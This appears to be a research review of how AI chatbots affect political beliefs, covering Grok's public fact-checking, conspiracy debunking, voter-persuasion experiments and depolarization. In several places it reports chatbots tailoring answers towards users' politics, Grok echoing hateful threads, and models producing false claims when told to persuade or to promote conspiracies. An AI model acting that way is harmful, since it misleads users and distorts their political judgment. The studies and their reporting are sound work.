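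Answering in public should make a chatbot less likely to adapt its answers to each user's views. When someone asks Grok about a post, they often doubt it while its author believes it, so Grok cannot agree with both. Other users can also object if Grok contradicts what it wrote elsewhere. This safeguard is only partial, since in July 2025 Grok echoed the hatred in the threads it was answering.

The evidence on accuracy is fairly encouraging. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts, and Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (57.9% compared with 59.3%). Because the fact-checkers often disagreed, their verdicts are an imperfect standard of truth. According to Vox, the result came from Grok's developer interface, so it does not establish that Grok's replies on X were as good.

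People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats, yet the two chatbots agreed on a majority of posts and strongly diverged on few. Grok also rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. If the chatbots had simply accommodated their users, they should have disagreed often, so these results favour the convergence argument, at least for checkable claims.

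Grok also reaches many posts that Community Notes does not. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that only 11.2% had attracted even one request for a note. Grok doesn't need approval from opposed raters, so it can call an election rumour false while raters are deadlocked over a note on the same post. But its answer is one reply in a thread rather than a correction attached to the post. As *Fact-check?* reports, Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, and many people who see the post probably never see the answer.

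## Experiments with people who ask chatbots

Researchers can use simulated users to audit how a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals, but not to learn whether real people would believe the answers. Real users may skim an answer, check it elsewhere or never ask the question. To measure effects on beliefs, researchers have randomly assigned volunteers to talk to a chatbot or do something else, then compared the groups.

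### Chatbots against search engines

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the 4 July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had recently asked one about politics or current affairs, or 13% of eligible voters. The question did not separate the election from other news, so the share who used a chatbot to decide how to vote may be smaller. When asked where they got their political information, 9% of respondents named chatbots and 54% named television. For the United States in 2026, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites estimates from 8% to 40% of adults, depending on the wording of the question.

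The team then ran an experiment with 1,147 UK residents. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), using a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). They rated 16 statements, half of them false, on a seven-point scale before and after the research. On the topics they researched, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The gain was 0.26 on the scale of the team's statistical model and differed by only 0.02 between chatbots and search. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on the task and searchers about 20.

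This is good evidence that chatbots were not much worse than search, but weaker evidence that the two were equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbot users could have learned anywhere from about a third less than searchers to about half more. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that differences of up to 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. They find it reassuring that their interval contains this whole range, but to show equivalence, it would have to fit inside the range.

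In another experiment with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed what people learned, compared with ordinary GPT-4o. The team also found no effect on extremism, but they counted only people who crossed from one side of the scale to the other. They would not have counted someone whose agreement with their own side rose from 5 to 7, which is the change one would expect from flattery.

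Researching a topic also made people's opinions somewhat more progressive, by about the same amount with chatbots as with search. The evidence may have supported more progressive views, or the web and the chatbots may share a slant, which comparing them would not reveal. None of the chatbots had a reputation for strong political bias, so the result may not extend to Grok.

### Arguing with conspiracy theories

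*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes the best-known experiments on changing beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. A language model condensed the theory into one claim, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the claim, answering each person's own reasons, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations took about eight minutes, according to IO+'s *AI chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. A fact-check of a sample of the chatbot's arguments found 99% to be true, according to Science Media Centre New Zealand.

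In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. With the corrected data, released that September, the main analyses include 2,044 people and the headline results still hold. Brendan Nyhan, who led the Facebook study of like-minded sources, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the effect in two of their own experiments.

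In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment, removing one possible cause at a time. The table gives the average fall in belief right after the conversation, in points out of 100. People started at about 81.

| What the chatbot did | Experiment 1 (1,290 people) | Experiment 2 (903 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued with evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| Informed, without trying to persuade | 11.6 | – |
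| Kept its replies short | 13.8 | – |
| Argued after a warning that it would try to persuade | 9.1 | – |
| Argued in what participants took to be a debate | 11.9 | – |
| Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | – |
| Sent one tailored message | – | 11.8 |
| Talked about something unrelated | – | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The other features may have contributed less, since the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points. The "inform" row is the most relevant to ordinary use, because few people open a chatbot that somebody has told to persuade them. But even the "inform" chatbot was given the belief at issue and supplied counterarguments to it.

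Most participants did not give up their theory. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing it switched to leaning against it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. A chatbot that answered their specific claims lowered their confidence more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, found that the method still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, which counts against the idea that people simply defer to machines.

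*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a study with 3,996 participants, found that chatbots could strengthen conspiracy beliefs as well as weaken them. Telling the chatbots to use only accurate information reduced the harm. So evidence gives the truth an advantage in these conversations mainly when the chatbot's operator requires accuracy.

### Campaigning for candidates and policies

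In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, so each group served as the comparison for the other. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the initial shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

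Lin and colleagues told the models to stick to facts, but the models still made false claims. In all three countries, they made more of them when arguing for right-wing candidates. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, attribute the difference to imbalances in the models' knowledge. An owner who wanted a neutral campaign adviser could therefore misinform one side's supporters more than the other's.

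The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and people rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

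The more persuasive versions were less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation under most instructions, and 78% of them were accurate. When instructed to supply information, it made more than 25, and 62% were accurate. On those figures, the instruction roughly doubled the number of true claims and quadrupled the number of false ones. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that neither Lin's nor Hackenburg's team showed that false claims persuade better than true ones. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing arguments runs out of good ones.

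This also explains why Costello's chatbot could be both accurate and persuasive. It argued against conspiracy theories and had plenty of true evidence to use, whereas Hackenburg's models had to defend whichever position the researchers gave them. Even accurate claims can mislead by omission, as David Rand, a co-author of all these studies, notes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

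Users may not notice the errors. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong. Users are more cautious if they suspect a chatbot of taking sides. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 Americans of views that academic economists share. The strongest warning about its political bias cut its persuasive effect by 28%. An owner who openly wants a chatbot to lean one way might therefore make it somewhat less persuasive.

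How much the back-and-forth adds is less clear. Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage over a generic message. In Costello's second experiment, a single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. That message already answered the participant's own reasons, which may be much of what a conversation normally contributes.

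### Chatbots that disagree with their users

Persuasion can also bring people closer together. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 American adults. A chatbot opposed each person's most polarized view on one of four topics, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version was firm and direct, while another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group chatted about a nonpolitical subject.

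People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than the control group. When the chatbot was also receptive, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them and were more willing to talk to such people again.

The reduction in extremity follows almost directly from the design, because a chatbot that always argues against someone's strongest opinion moves that person towards the middle whenever it persuades them. The effect on feelings is more informative, because the blunt and receptive versions both disagreed with the user and differed in manner. Neither result shows that chatbots reduce polarization by default, since the audits found that several tend to shift towards the user's side.

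Other teams have given the chatbot a partisan identity. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes asking a simulated "typical Republican" about environmental policy, while a control group debated cats and dogs. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot with a stated party and position. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with a participant from its own party or agreeing with one from the opposing party.

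Some of the benefit may come simply from having to think through an argument. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared AI dialogues, which lasted a median of 16 minutes, with demanding writing tasks that involved no AI. Among its 527 participants, the effects depended on how the researchers had designed the dialogue.

### Why users report so little doubt

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed more than 2,000 people in 70 countries about AI and mental health. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, social platforms were nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make people doubt their beliefs. Yet 77% wished that AI did more to offer other viewpoints and corrections.

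The survey and the experiments can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the experiments estimate the effect of being contradicted, while the survey also reflects how rarely that happens. Suppose a chatbot contradicts its user in 2 of every 100 conversations and raises doubts in half of those, while a social network shows opposing posts in 30 of every 100 sessions and raises doubts in a tenth of those. The chatbot is five times as effective when it disagrees, but it raises doubts in 1% of conversations, compared with 3% of sessions on the network.

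People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, because they cannot know what they would have believed otherwise. In the UK survey, 60% of those who had asked chatbots about politics felt that chatbots had not influenced their voting intentions. They may have been right, but participants in an experiment could say the same after their views had shifted by several points. A survey that measures doubt also doesn't distinguish a person who questions a false belief after a good correction from one who questions a true belief after reading a lie. A low rate of doubt could mean that chatbots flatter people or spread fewer falsehoods.

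### A few minutes of chat and weeks of feed

The 8 to 15 points from chatbots mostly can't be compared with the smaller effects of feeds, because the outcomes are too different. Hackenburg's participants rated the issue that the chatbot had just argued about. Gauthier and colleagues asked X users about many issues after seven weeks, without choosing which ones the feed would cover. If a chatbot moved someone by ten points on one issue out of 20 and didn't change their view on the others, an average across all 20 would rise by half a point.

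The X and chatbot experiments are easier to compare on warmth towards political opponents. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, changing how many hostile posts people saw on X shifted their warmth by about two degrees out of 100. Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot also raised warmth. The measures still differ, because X users rated the other party, while the chatbot's users rated people who disagreed with them.

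People also encounter chatbots and feeds differently. In most of these experiments, volunteers spent minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had told to persuade, inform or disagree. Nature Asia points out that Lin's participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. A feed reaches people by default, over weeks, when they open the app for other reasons. If 2% of voters had a conversation that moved them ten points, the average voter would move 0.2 points. A feed that moved half of all voters by one point would move the average voter 0.5 points. The review *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes public opinion, partly because most people consume little political news.

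PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment somewhat closer to everyday use. Its 1,912 participants read short AI summaries of two historical events, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919. The summaries shifted political opinions even when nobody had told the model to take a side. But participants read what the researchers gave them and could not ask their own questions.

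Studies of people's own chatbot use in 2026 have not yet measured whether it changes their beliefs. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms. Switching memory on moved the answers slightly towards each user's party. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate* (2026) found that political comments written with ChatGPT echoed the posts they answered but were less hostile. That study did not assign people to use ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from other commenters.

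*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month study of ordinary chatbot use. It suggests that regular use could either moderate people or reflect their own views back at them, and notes that no long field experiment has adequately tested either possibility. A provider could run such a test fairly easily by switching memory off for a random half of consenting users and surveying both halves months later.
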